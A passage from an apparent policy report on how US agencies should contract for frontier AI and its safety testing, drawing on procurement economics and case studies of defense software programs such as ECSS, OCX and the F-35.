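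These numbers are invented, and nobody has estimated them for AI. The model is still useful for thinking about how to draft a safety requirement, because a well-chosen sentence can cover many situations. For example, a rule that each new version must do at least as well on a refusal test as the old one covers every later update, and it takes about as much work to write as a test tied to one named version. Such wording raises τ and makes a fixed price more workable. But if the supplier adds a feature that lets the AI system operate a computer by itself, a test made of written requests will miss most of the new danger, and the parties will have to negotiate.

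The model also treats the value lost after a gap as given. In practice, that loss depends on how easily the agency can switch to another supplier. If it can't switch, the supplier may use the agency's dependence to extract better terms, which economists call hold-up, and v(0) falls further.

### Evidence from buildings and jet engines

Bajari and colleagues tested the theory on nonresidential building projects in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Private owners, who could choose how to award contracts, negotiated with a contractor on 43% of their 4,087 projects, held open bidding on 18%, and invited selected firms to bid on most of the rest. Public owners, most of whom were legally required to hold open bidding, did so on 97% of their 21,511 projects.

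As the theory predicts, private owners negotiated more often on bigger projects and on those involving more kinds of work. In the largest sample, doubling both a project's estimated value and its floor area raised the odds of negotiation by about 25%. Owners also negotiated more when builders were busy and fewer were free to bid.

This supports the model only indirectly, because the data do not record which type of contract the owners signed or how the buildings turned out. For contract types, Bajari and colleagues relied on industry sources, who said that most negotiated contracts are cost-plus and nearly all auctioned ones are fixed-price. Owners may also have negotiated because they wanted the contractor's advice on the design, and the data cannot separate that motive from the one in the model. In the journal version of the study, Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009) wrote that auctions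 "may perform poorly" on complex projects; the earlier version omitted "may".

The building study also describes how a contractor who spots a flaw in the plans that will lead to $1 million of profitable changes can underbid rivals who haven't noticed it. An AI supplier could do the same if it knew that it would soon retire the model named in the agency's acceptance test. The agency would then award the contract to the bidder that best understood the test's weakness. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* offers some evidence of a similar pattern. It reports that opening US defense contracts to more bidders lowered the initial price but worsened cost overruns and delays.

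Reynolds studied a single product in much more detail, spending 81 days at an Air Force installation reading every contract through which the service had bought one type of aircraft engine from two makers. The 13 contracts and their modifications contained 44 purchases between 1970 and 1987. None of the contracts was cost-plus, so the study is about how firmly the parties fixed the price. At the firmest, they agreed on a price at signing. Often they agreed only on a ceiling and settled the actual price later. At the loosest, they set provisional targets for cost and profit and renegotiated them once production had begun.

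The parties fixed the price less firmly when delivery was further off and when the engine needed more engineering changes. They fixed it more firmly when the supplier and its sister companies had often gone to court. The litigation result held up in every estimate, but the engineering result disappeared in one of the tests that tried to correct for cause and effect running both ways, and came back only after Reynolds allowed for a trend over time. With 44 purchases and two suppliers, it is hard to put much weight on the engineering result.

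Crocker and Reynolds (1993), in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, concluded from Air Force engine contracts that the parties left gaps where filling them would have cost more than it saved. As with the buildings, this is evidence about what buyers chose, and it doesn't show that the engines were cheaper or better as a result. It is a little circular to argue that people must have chosen well because they chose as the theory predicts.

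Still, the Air Force's middle option would suit safety testing. An agency could set a ceiling price for each future round of tests when it signs the contract, then agree on the actual price once it knows what the round involves. Given the result on litigation, Anthropic and the Pentagon would presumably want any new agreement after their lawsuit to spell out more in advance, even though the technology is a reason to leave more open.

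### Safety work that nobody can verify

In the model, a buyer gets what it asked for whenever the contract covers the situation. That assumption is fair for a wall, which an inspector can measure, but poor for much safety work. An agency can count how many requests an AI system refuses, but it can't easily tell whether the supplier's staff spent a week seriously looking for ways around the safeguards or gave up after an afternoon.

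Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in 1991. In their theory, a worker divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays well for the measurable ones, the worker neglects the others. The employer may do better with a weaker reward, even though the worker then puts less effort into the measurable tasks. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny reached a related conclusion in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), with prisons as their main example. A private operator keeps what it saves by cutting costs, so it will make cuts that reduce quality unless the contract prohibits them. A public manager gains less from such savings, so has less reason to make them, but also less reason to innovate.

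People in the building trade seem to agree. Bajari and colleagues cite a 1986 survey of 36 projects in which buyers and contractors reported that fixed prices gave weaker incentives for quality and caused more adversarial relationships. Performance bonds are a partial remedy in construction. If the contractor fails to build to the specification, the bonding company has to pay up to the amount of the bid, so it has a reason to avoid careless builders. Software contracts rarely have anything similar.

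A fixed price per token gives an AI supplier a similar temptation. A classifier that checks each request for signs of misuse uses computing power, so a cheaper and weaker one increases the profit on every token. The agency may not notice the weakness until someone gets dangerous help. But a frontier developer runs most of its safeguards for all its customers and has its reputation to protect, so the form of one government contract will hardly affect those safeguards. The contract's form matters more for work done only for the government, such as testing a special version for a classified network, because outsiders can see very little of that work and bad publicity is a weak deterrent.

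A cost-plus contract removes the supplier's reason to skimp, but it doesn't reward good work, because the supplier is reimbursed for an unimaginative test just as it is for a good one. Reimbursement also doesn't cover what the supplier gives up by taking its best safety researchers off its next commercial model, so the supplier may assign the agency whichever researchers are available.

A better remedy is to take some of the work away from the supplier. In an earlier version of their paper, Bajari and Tadelis (2000) applied their model to the choice between making and buying a product, and concluded that complex products are better made in-house. A government can't realistically train its own frontier model, but it can write and run its own tests, or hire an evaluator with no stake in the result. The agency then pays the developer for a model that passes and doesn't have to judge how hard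 the developer tried.

### What US rules allow

Frontier developers mostly sell agencies a version of what they sell everyone else, at a discount. The FAR treats such purchases as commercial. Under its rewritten part on commercial buying, also in *FAR Overhaul*, agencies must use fixed prices "to the maximum extent practicable" and may not use cost-plus contracts. Agencies already follow this text, although the council that writes the FAR has yet to make it a formal rule. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the council published proposed rules in June and September and still had one last set to issue.

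Even without the ban, a cost-plus contract for access to a model would be hard to manage. One training run serves millions of customers, and the parties would have to decide what share of its cost to charge to a single agency. The government has accounting standards for such questions, but generally exempts commercial purchases from them. The developer would also have to disclose its costs to the government, which companies with many other customers tend to resist. In defense, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the engine maker Pratt & Whitney exploited its position as sole supplier by withholding sales and cost data, according to a finding quoted by POGO, a watchdog group.

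The rules allow some flexibility on price. A fixed price can rise or fall with the supplier's published prices, which is useful in a market where those prices change often. But this adjustment covers only the price of access, not extra testing. An agency can also buy commercial services by the hour if it holds a competition, the public commonly buys the service that way, and the contracting officer finds in writing that a fixed price is unsuitable.

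Two other commercial rules directly affect safety. Agencies must rely on the supplier to do all the testing needed, before it presents a service to the government, to show that the service meets the contract. Agencies should also generally not require technical information about commercial software that the supplier doesn't customarily give the public. Neither rule prevents the government from running its own tests afterwards, and GSA's clause reserves the government's right to do so. But a supplier that wanted to keep its internal test results private could cite both rules.

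The executive order *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, issued on April 30, 2026, made fixed-price contracts the default across the government. A contracting officer must now justify any other type in writing. The agency head must also approve any such contract above $100 million at the Pentagon or $10 million at most civilian agencies. Only the part of a contract that isn't fixed-price counts toward these thresholds. Research and development contracts do not need the agency head's approval. The corresponding changes to the FAR took effect on July 15.

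The order may suit office supplies better than custom technology. In *Measuring the Readiness Cost of One-Size-Shoe-Fits-All Public Policy*, Besselman, Arora and Larkey argued that reformers had taken a method designed for commodities in competitive markets and applied it to custom military items without competition, where it may not give the lowest cost. A frontier model on the open market is not a commodity, but it has competitors. A version adapted for one classified network may have none once the agency has built its work around it. A heavily adapted product may also no longer count as commercial, in which case the ban on cost-plus contracts would not apply. The Pentagon can avoid the ban more simply by using other transaction agreements, because the FAR doesn't govern their payment terms.

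### Fixed-price access with separately paid safety work

An agency could split the purchase, paying a fixed price for access to the model and buying the safety work of evaluation and adaptation separately. Extending the earlier example to two jobs, each with the same values and costs as before, shows why this might help. Assume that access has a 10% chance of an unforeseen gap, that the safety work has a 70% chance, and that writing the contracts costs nothing. The two jobs are together worth 68 to the agency if both are fixed-price or both are cost-plus, and 75.5 if access is fixed-price and the safety work is cost-plus.

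The agency usually can't copy this arrangement directly because of the ban on cost-plus contracts for commercial purchases, but it can come close in several ways, depending on how well it can describe the work.

For routine testing, the agency can agree on a list of fixed prices at the start. The contract might set a price of $40,000 for each new set of up to 500 test requests, with results due within ten working days. The agency then has to estimate only the rough size of a test in advance and can decide later which dangers to test for. This should be the first choice because it complies with the preference for fixed prices and leaves little to negotiate later.

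Adapting the model is harder to price in advance. If a test reveals a weakness, fixing it might take one engineer two days or a team two months, so hourly rates with a ceiling make more sense. The commercial rules allow hourly contracts only after a competition. Usually only the developer can change its own model's safeguards, so it has no competitors for that work after the award. The agency should therefore ask for hourly rates while developers are still competing to supply access.

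The agency can use a cost-plus contract to commission research on dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. The supplier needs an accounting system that can separate the project's costs from its other costs. A university or research institute that already does federal research is more likely to have such a system than a young AI company, and is also more independent. The access contract then has to let this outside evaluator test the model, including the version that officials use.

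The main risk in splitting the purchase is that the supplier will move work from the fixed-price part to the hourly part. It might call the ordinary repair of a broken filter "adaptation", or skip its own tests after an update and wait for the agency to order them. The contract can reduce this risk by stating what the fixed price for access includes. At a minimum, that should be the supplier's usual safety tests on every new version and the repair of any safeguard that its own update has weakened. The agency would pay extra only when it asks for something new. Some disputes will remain, because it isn't always clear whether a filter failed because the supplier changed the model or because attackers became more skilled.

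The agency may also stop ordering the tests, because a separate budget line for evaluation is easy to cut when money is short. A safety duty included in the price of access, by contrast, stays in force until someone amends the contract. A guaranteed minimum number of test rounds each year would protect against such cuts, but it would have to be small enough for the agency to afford under any budget.

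An award fee could reward the quality that nobody can verify. The rules permit this bonus on top of a fixed price where officials cannot measure performance objectively, and the contract still counts as fixed-price if the bonus depends only on factors other than cost. Such a contract also avoids the new approval requirements, and the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) predicts that agencies will use more of them for that reason. Officials could reward a supplier that reported a weakness early or gave evaluators real help, without having to prove anything to a tribunal, because the decision is the government's alone.

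The same discretion that lets officials reward candor about safety also lets them reward a model whose answers flatter the administration, so the written plan that the rules require for every award fee should state the safety criteria narrowly. A small agency may find that the plan, the board of reviewers and the regular assessments cost more than the bonus is worth. The bonus should also come on top of firm minimum requirements. If a new version of a model loses its protection against requests for help with cyberattacks, the supplier should be in breach of contract, not just lose a bonus.

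## What does it cost to reopen a contract, and who has the stronger hand?

An agency can agree in advance on prices only for the safety work it foresees. For anything else, it has to reopen a signed contract. The resulting delay, disputes and negotiation create an adaptation cost on top of the cost of the extra work. The price of that work depends heavily on which side could more easily walk away.

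### What changes add to the price of a road

*Adaption Costs in Public Procurement Auctions*, a teaching exercise built on 1999 to 2005 contracts from California's transport department, Caltrans, describes how the department auctions road work. Caltrans engineers list the items a job needs and estimate the quantities. Contractors offer a price for each item, and the lowest total at the estimated quantities wins. The estimates often turn out to be wrong once work begins, and the two sides have to renegotiate.

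*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates what these changes cost in highway paving. Contractors don't report adaptation costs, so the paper infers them from how much more contractors bid on jobs that went on to need more changes. It estimates them at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid (7% to 13% in an earlier version). Contractors' markups were much smaller, so a road agency could save more by making changes easier than by reducing its contractors' profits.

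The estimated adaptation cost was $2.20 for every dollar of work added to the original quantities. That seems high, and costs inferred from bids may also reflect other reasons why contractors charge more for messy jobs.

On a $2 million AI order, 7.5% to 14% would be $150,000 to $280,000. The true figure could be lower, because a software company has no road crew standing idle during negotiations. It could also be higher, because a new test for biological misuse is harder to price than a ton of asphalt.

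Bidders who expect changes can raise all their prices, so the government pays for the expected haggling in advance. They can also charge more for the items they expect to grow and less for the others. Suppose the engineers estimate that a job needs 1,000 tons of asphalt and 1,000 cubic yards of digging, and that each ton or yard costs the contractor $100. A contractor who expects the job to need 1,300 tons and 700 yards can bid $120 for asphalt and $80 for digging. The total bid is still $200,000, but the government ends up paying $212,000.

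An AI supplier could do the same with its prices for safety tests. If the agency compares bids assuming two test rounds a year, a bidder that expects ten will offer low prices for tokens and high prices for tests. It may well win, and the agency will then hesitate to order each test. The agency can guard against this by comparing bids at several volumes of testing, or by capping the price per round.

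### More bidders, lower prices and worse performance

An agency might hope to protect itself by attracting more bidders. In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker studied what happened when the Pentagon did this. Federal rules required agencies to use a government-wide website to advertise most contracts expected to be worth more than $25,000. Advertising smaller contracts was optional. A $24,000 contract is much like a $26,000 one, so any sudden difference in results at the threshold probably comes from the advertising.

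The study covered about 86,000 fixed-price contracts from fiscal years 2015 to 2019, each worth $10,000 to $40,000. Buyers advertised about 30% of contracts just below the $25,000 threshold and 50% of those just above it. Some buyers kept their estimates under the threshold to avoid advertising, but correcting for this changed the results little.

Advertising a contract increased the number of bids by about 60% and lowered the price by 6%. It also made a cost overrun 7.6 percentage points more likely and a delay 5 points more likely. These are large effects, given that only about one contract in ten overran. Prices fell by 9.6% in the most complex quarter of purchases and 4% in the simplest, but the extra overruns and delays were concentrated in the most complex quarter.

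Advertising increased overruns and delays mainly because it attracted firms that bid low and then performed poorly, and officials almost always had to accept the lowest quote that met the specification. When the researchers compared contracts held by the same firm, the effects shrank and were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. According to their model, the Pentagon would save about $104 million a year by advertising nearly all of its simplest purchases and few of its most complex ones. Coviello and Mariniello (2014) studied a similar rule in Italy and found no effect on delays, but the Italian auctions excluded the lowest bids, so firms that bid recklessly low were less likely to win.

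Every agency already knows who the frontier developers are, so advertising an AI contract is unlikely to find another. The finding matters more for resellers, because several may offer the same model, and the cheapest may have the least influence over the developer when the agency wants a new safety requirement. An agency should make bidders show that the developer has accepted its terms on testing and notice, and compare prices only among those that can.

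Competition can still save a lot of money. In *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024) found that a lack of competition and the capacity of the transport department in charge were two important drivers of the cost of American roads.

### Busy officials write thinner contracts

*Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms* (Warren and Huff, 2012) examines a similar capacity shortage in federal purchasing, using about 150,000 contracts from 85 civilian offices. Between fiscal years 2000 and 2010, federal contract spending grew from just over $200 billion to more than $500 billion, while the number of contracting officers rose by only 34%.

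*Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms* (Warren 2014), the journal version, relied on jumps in workload that followed retirements, because offices with harder contracts tend to hire more people, which would make a simple comparison of well-staffed and short-staffed offices misleading. In the earlier version, 10% more contracting officers raised the share of contracts open to full competition by about four percentage points, from an average of about 40%. The same increase made service contracts about 2.5 points less likely to need a substantive modification, against an average of 43%. The second estimate is fairly uncertain, and the study found no clear effect on modifications across all types of purchase.

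In the same study's sample of 4.6 million Pentagon contracts, busier officers also wrote contracts that were more likely to need renegotiating. Unlike busy civilian officers, who used fewer fixed-price contracts, they used more. This combination is awkward because filling a gap in a contract costs more when the price is fixed.

An overworked contracting officer buying AI will probably paste in GSA's standard clause and add nothing, so the order won't include a test the model must pass. GSA could draft a list of tests for agencies to choose from and ask developers to quote each test at a single price for all agencies.

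### How hold-up works

Suppose that, a year into a contract, an agency wants its supplier to monitor for a newly discovered kind of misuse. The monitoring would cost the supplier $1 million. Switching to a rival that already does this would cost the agency $4 million in new software connections, testing and training. The supplier won't accept less than $1 million and the agency won't pay more than $4 million, so the price could be anywhere in between. If they split the difference, the agency pays $2.5 million, and the supplier gains $1.5 million above its costs because it is hard to replace.

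This assumes the agency insists on the monitoring. If the monitoring is worth only $2 million to the agency, it will refuse to pay more. The supplier doesn't know the agency's limit, so it may ask for $2.5 million and lose the sale. The agency then lacks a protection worth twice what it would have cost to provide. Hold-up can therefore cause harm even when no one overpays, because officials stop asking for safety requirements they expect to be expensive.

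Both sides can narrow the range before they sign. While several developers are still competing for the contract, the agency might get an option to buy the monitoring later at a fixed price of $1.2 million. Or it could keep a second supplier connected from the start. If that cut the cost of switching to $1.5 million, the first supplier could charge no more than that for the monitoring.

### Introductory discounts and the cost of leaving

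GSA's OneGov program, which negotiates government-wide prices, first offered frontier AI for almost nothing. Google charged each agency $0.47 for a year of Gemini, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. In August, Robles (2026) reported in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* that GSA had already extended some of the program's deals and was negotiating new ones.

Prices then began to rise. In September, OpenAI moved from a flat fee to charging for use (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Anthropic followed in October with 40% off token use and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). GSA also started charging agencies for its own AI platform, which had been free (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

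This doesn't prove that the suppliers were exploiting anyone, since a $1 price was never going to last and the new prices are still discounts. But the timing gave agencies little chance to look elsewhere. GSA and Anthropic had extended the $1 deal by a month, to October 31 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Wilkinson reported its replacement only four days before that date, which is too little time for an agency to plan a move to a new model. Google's $0.47 deal expired on Sunday, November 15, and Will (2026) reported another extension three days later in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

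If a contract has no minimum purchase, the agency can legally stop buying at any time. But switching models is expensive because the agency has tuned its instructions to the current model, connected it to databases, obtained security approvals and trained staff. If it uses AI agents, it also has to recheck each of their tasks with the new model. Habit may matter too. Carril and colleagues estimated that defense buyers cared about price and overruns but also favored incumbent suppliers.

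Agencies also have few developers to choose from. The Pentagon made its 2025 frontier AI awards to only four. Those four compete hard, though, and the Pentagon moved its Maven platform off Claude within months once it decided to. A small agency with three software engineers would find such a move much harder.

OpenAI's new deal with GSA gives the government some protection on price. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post based on GSA's published terms, lists "most-favored pricing protections", a progress check after one year, and a requirement that OpenAI give GSA data on use and savings. Most-favored pricing normally means that no comparable customer gets a better price. This is useful for tokens, which OpenAI sells to everyone, but it does little for a safety test that only the government wants, because no other customer buys one. Hold-up is therefore most likely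 over safety work done specially for the government.

The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast, so an agency that fixed its price per token for three years would soon be overpaying. A percentage discount avoids some of this problem. OpenAI's deal runs through 2028, as Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, but agencies will pay half of the list price at the time, which OpenAI still sets. A shorter contract would let an agency switch to a cheaper rival if it could afford to.

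### When the government has the stronger hand

Hold-up can also work against the supplier. Suppose a developer spends $3 million adapting its model for one classified network, where it expects to earn $5 million in fees and spend $1 million on running costs, for a profit of $1 million. Once it has spent the $3 million, walking away would mean giving up $4 million in fees net of running costs. If the agency then demands an extra safety requirement that costs $2 million to meet, and refuses to pay for it, the developer will do better to accept and lose $1 million overall than to quit and lose $3 million.

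Governments are well placed to demand changes to a contract. They can end contracts for their own convenience, and they can change policies and laws that the supplier has to follow. The Pentagon went further in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic by blacklisting the company, and other developers presumably know that they could face the same treatment.

An agency could use this power to extract safety protections for free, but only once. Developers that expect such treatment will charge more at the start or offer only their standard product, and the custom work they refuse may include the safety testing that a classified network most needs. The agency can reassure them by paying for the adaptation when they complete it, instead of through later fees, or by promising to cover unrecovered costs if it ends the contract early. Either arrangement could leave taxpayers paying for a model that nobody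 uses.

The hope of further business may restrain both sides. A 2004 study by Corts and Singh, which Warren and Huff discuss, found that oil companies used more cost-plus contracts with drilling firms as they gained experience with those firms. Corts and Singh thought the prospect of repeat work discouraged the drillers from running up costs. Officials who expect to need a developer again have a similar reason to treat it fairly, but an election can replace the officials who made promises to it.

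### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Priced option | Fixes the price of a change while bidders still compete | A fee or higher price, perhaps for work the agency never orders |
| Short term with renewal | Lets the agency use cheaper or safer rivals | Frequent negotiations, and less investment by the supplier |
| Two suppliers | Makes switching cheaper and quicker | Duplicate connections, approvals and tests |
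| Portability duties | Let the agency take its data and records elsewhere | Work for the supplier, which it will include in its price |
| Procedure for changes | Gets work started before the parties agree on a price | Cost records, supervision and someone to settle disputes |

A priced option gives the agency the right to order a described piece of work at a set price. In the monitoring example, the agency could order the work for $1.2 million instead of the $2.5 million it might otherwise pay, saving $1.3 million. If there is a 50% chance that it will need the monitoring, the agency should be willing to pay up to $650,000 for the option. An option is usually the best remedy for safety work that officials can describe, such as another round of testing or a longer overlap between old and new models. It fails when the danger is too new to describe. It also works badly if the monitoring turns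 out to cost the supplier $3 million, because the supplier will then do as little as the wording allows.

Short contracts appeal to buyers when prices are falling quickly, but if switching still costs $4 million, a one-year contract mainly gives the supplier a chance to ask for more every year. The agency is better off signing for one year and holding several options to renew on the same safety terms, at a price that can fall with the market. The agency can then leave, but the supplier can't use the renewal to drop a safety requirement. The supplier will want something in return, and will be reluctant to spend much on adaptations for a customer that may leave in a year. Each renewal also takes time that contracting officers may not have.

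Keeping a second supplier is the most expensive remedy for a small agency and probably the most valuable for a critical system. In the example, it cuts the likely price of the monitoring from $2.5 million to about $1.25 million. If keeping the second model ready costs $500,000 a year, it pays for itself through lower prices only if the agency needs a change of that size at least every two and a half years. But a second supplier also makes the agency readier to suspend a model after a bad test result.

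GSA's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic require no minimum purchase, so an agency can sign up a second supplier cheaply. But an unused contract gives the agency little leverage over its main supplier, so it has to send the second model some real work, perhaps a tenth of the total, and run its safety tests on both models. It should also check that the two products don't depend on the same developer or cloud host.

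Portability duties are cheaper. The agency can require the supplier to hand over its data, instructions, activity logs and test results in a form that other companies can use, and to help with the move for a set number of weeks. This might cut the cost of switching from $4 million to $3 million, which would lower the likely price of the monitoring to $2 million. Portability duties can't cut the switching cost much further, because instructions that work well with Claude may work badly with Gemini, and a supplier that has adapted its model for the agency is unlikely to give the weights to a competitor. The agency should own its test questions and keep copies, so it can try them on a new model before switching.

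The building trade has a useful procedure for changes that nobody foresaw. Chakravarty and MacLeod (2006), in *Construction Contracts*, studied the standard forms that the American Institute of Architects has published since 1914. These forms allow the owner of a building to order a change, which the contractor must carry out. The owner pays the extra costs, which the contractor must document. Minor adjustments, such as moving a planned wall by a few inches, are free.

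Their main example is a homeowner who agrees to pay $5,000 to have a house painted pink, then learns that the local rules require grey and carry a $10,000 fine. New paint would cost $1,000. If a court would enforce the contract exactly as written, the painter could demand as much as $9,000 for the change, because the owner would still be better off than if they kept the pink house and paid the fine. Under the standard forms, the owner pays $1,000 for the new paint and the painter keeps the original profit.

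An AI contract could let the agency order new safety work in the same way, with the supplier starting within a week and an independent expert settling any dispute over the cost within a month. This would have prevented the hold-up in the monitoring example. But AI costs are harder to document than the cost of paint, which is also a problem for cost-plus contracts. The supplier also needs a limit on how much work the agency can order, or the government could hold up the supplier. An annual ceiling, above which the two sides have to negotiate, would protect both the supplier's plans and the agency's budget.

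## Why did large defense software contracts fail when requirements changed?

The construction industry's procedure for changes works when the owner knows what to change and the contractor can document the cost. Both conditions have often been missing from the Pentagon's large software projects. Three of its programs ran into trouble under three different payment arrangements, so comparing them helps show how much the type of contract matters.

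| Program | How the government paid | Early price or estimate | Growth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSS, for Air Force logistics | Firm fixed price | $628 million with all options (2006) | About $1 billion spent on the whole program | Cancelled in 2012 |
| OCX, for controlling GPS satellites | Cost-plus, with incentives | $886 million (2010) | Contract at $1.98 billion by 2015 | Cancelled in April 2026 |
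| Block 4 and TR-3, for the F-35 fighter | Base profit plus incentive fees | $10.6 billion for Block 4 | $16.5 billion by 2021, for a list of upgrades since cut | Continuing, at least five years late |

### A fixed price for work nobody had described

The Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS) was meant to replace more than 420 Air Force logistics systems with commercial software from Oracle. In September 2006, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) won a firm-fixed-price order to adapt the software for the Air Force. Route Fifty's *Air Force awards $628m task order to CSC* (2006) put the order at $627.8 million. That was the total over six and a half years if the Air Force exercised every option, according to a company announcement carried by DefenceTalk. Officials expected the full system by January 2013.

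The Air Force fixed the price of its Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS) before it knew what it needed the software to do. *Root Cause Analysis of the Expeditionary Combat Support System Program* (Bliss, 2013), the Pentagon's official explanation of the failure, concluded that the service never adequately worked out how its logistics staff did their jobs or how they would do them with the new software. The Air Force left the contractor, CSC, to take the lead in writing the requirements. *The Air Force's Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS)*, by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, presented the program as a "cautionary tale" about neglecting to analyze how staff work and how that would change.

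The original plan was to change the Air Force's habits to suit the software. But whenever a logistics expert wanted something the software didn't do, officials and CSC found it easier to customize the software. Each customization could require a contract change at a new price. Bliss found that these changes in effect reimbursed CSC for all its costs. The Air Force therefore bore the risk of a cost-plus contract without being able to see CSC's spending, as buyers normally can under such a contract.

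The Air Force could order changes and pay for them, but it had trouble getting CSC to report its progress. It had planned to use earned value management, a method that compares the budget for finished work with what the work actually cost. In CSC's early figures, the two were equal in every period, which is implausible for any large project. The program office later dropped the method, saying it was ineffective under a fixed price. In December 2009, three years after the award, the Pentagon told the Air Force to add cost and software reporting to the existing contract.

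Better data did help reveal the program's problems. In late 2010 the Air Force divided the first part of the system into four pilots and began tracking them properly, and by September 2011 the figures showed that the program was still missing its targets. But the Air Force took another 14 months to recommend cancellation. During the restructuring, the program office kept advertising the benefits of the whole system, which it had once estimated at $12.3 billion, although it had permission to build only the first part, worth $677 million.

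The Air Force logistics program cost about $1 billion and produced what one senior manager called "negligible" capability, according to Federal Times' *Report details factors behind flameout on $1B Air Force logistics project* (2013). According to an internal Air Force inquiry, the service could reuse much of the work. But the Air Force went back to maintaining and modernizing its old systems, so the reusable work can't have included what it needed most.

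### Security rules that the supplier expected to be waived

In February 2010 the Air Force awarded Raytheon an $886 million cost-plus contract for the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX), the ground software for a new generation of GPS satellites. Raytheon was to deliver it in two blocks, in August 2015 and March 2016. The Air Force had already paid Raytheon and Northrop Grumman about $160 million each to build competing prototypes. It chose Raytheon before holding a preliminary design review, partly to avoid paying both companies until the review. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, criticized this decision in *GPS* (2015) because programs that start before such a review tend to have more problems.

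Cybersecurity caused much of the trouble. A Pentagon cybersecurity directive applied to OCX from the start, but earlier programs had routinely obtained waivers from parts of it, and Raytheon reasonably expected the same. As cyber threats grew, the Air Force decided to waive nothing. Raytheon told GAO that it had not understood how much of the directive it would have to implement until as late as 2013. It would be a little misleading to call this a security requirement added late, because only the government's willingness to grant waivers had changed.

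The two sides also disagreed about what the contract covered. Raytheon had used open-source code without ensuring that it met the security rules. The Air Force learned of this only through an audit in August 2012, and regarded it as a breach of the agreed software development plan. Raytheon replied that the contract did not specify how thoroughly it had to scan such code. The government could insist on the repairs, but it paid for most of them because the contract was cost-plus.

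Other requirements also kept changing. The Air Force expected its new satellites to be ready before OCX, so in January 2012 it had Raytheon split off an early version that could launch and test them. Raytheon had to redo its development plan two years into the work, and then the satellites ran about three years late. The Air Force also revised the specifications for OCX's links to other government systems. Raytheon estimated that nearly two-thirds of the requirements in place at the August 2011 design review had changed by mid-2012.

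Officials were warned repeatedly about delays. An independent team told the Pentagon in October 2011 that the first block would be 15 to 19 months late, and raised its estimate to 24 months in February 2012. In April 2012, the Air Force told the Pentagon's acquisition chief to expect an 11-month delay. In March 2013, the independent team forecast completion in 2018, but that September the Air Force was still promising December 2016. The team's advice wasn't binding, and the Air Force could keep presenting its own, more optimistic estimates.

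The Pentagon later tried setting limits in advance. In May 2015 it established five "tripwires" for cost and schedule, and within a month Raytheon forecast that it would breach four of them, according to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2016). The tripwires gave warning, but nobody had settled what would happen after a breach. The breaches led to another high-level review, which agreed on a delay of 24 months, although the Air Force's own cost officials had just projected 47.

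The Space Force, which had taken over GPS, formally accepted OCX in July 2025, TechRadar reported, almost ten years after the first block was due. It cancelled the program the following April. Inside GNSS's *Space Force Terminates GPS Next Generation Ground Control Program After $6.27 Billion* attributes the decision to pervasive failures in integrated testing that Raytheon and the government could not fix in time. The whole program cost $6.27 billion, compared with the Air Force's 2012 estimate of $3.5 billion. The GPS satellites will stay on the existing control system, which Lockheed Martin manages, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges* (2026).

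### Fees for late fighters

The F-35's Block 4 program adds weapons, radar improvements and other upgrades to the aircraft. Many depend on Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion package of new computing hardware and software. The Pentagon pays for this work through a series of development and production contracts, so there is no single original price. In 2018, the Pentagon planned to deliver 66 Block 4 capabilities by 2026. It then added and removed capabilities several times, and in 2023 began cutting the list to what it could realistically deliver. Officials expect to complete the shorter list in 2031 at the earliest, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025).

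TR-3 fell about three years behind. Its main processor had an immature design, so the supplier delivered too few processors, too late. The software was unstable, and test pilots found that it did not reliably start up. These problems delayed new aircraft. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before.

Lockheed earns a base profit on each jet and can earn extra fees for meeting targets, including on-time delivery. For two batches of jets delivered between 2021 and 2024, the contract paid part of the on-time fee for any jet up to 60 days late, with the amount shrinking each day. GAO found that these terms allowed Lockheed to earn a large percentage of the fee even as its deliveries got later.

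For later batches, officials saw that the TR-3 delays would cost Lockheed most of its punctuality fee, so they modified the contract to let Lockheed earn some of the money in other ways. More than $100 million went to improving Lockheed's software laboratories, and more than $100 million to repairs, TR-3 hardware, a new sensor system and test equipment. This had some logic, because officials believed problems in these areas were delaying the aircraft. But a supplier has less reason to fear losing a bonus if it expects to get the money back as help with the underlying problem. GAO pointed out that withholding the fee altogether would have saved taxpayers millions.

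The engine contract had a different flaw. In 2024, Pratt & Whitney delivered all 123 engines late, by an average of 155 days. The contract's lateness penalty cost the company more than $10 million over three batches. But the contract also paid fees for passing quality tests and keeping assembly time down, and Pratt & Whitney did well on both. It earned between 37% and 78% of the available fees, worth tens of millions of dollars. A penalty that looks severe on its own can be too small to matter when the supplier counts all its fees.

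The Pentagon had also paid Lockheed $1.7 billion for F-35 maintenance by July 2025 despite the fleet's poor readiness, according to an audit described in *Lockheed still paid $1.7 billion despite poor readiness rate of F-35s* (Stassis, 2025).

### How the withheld payments worked

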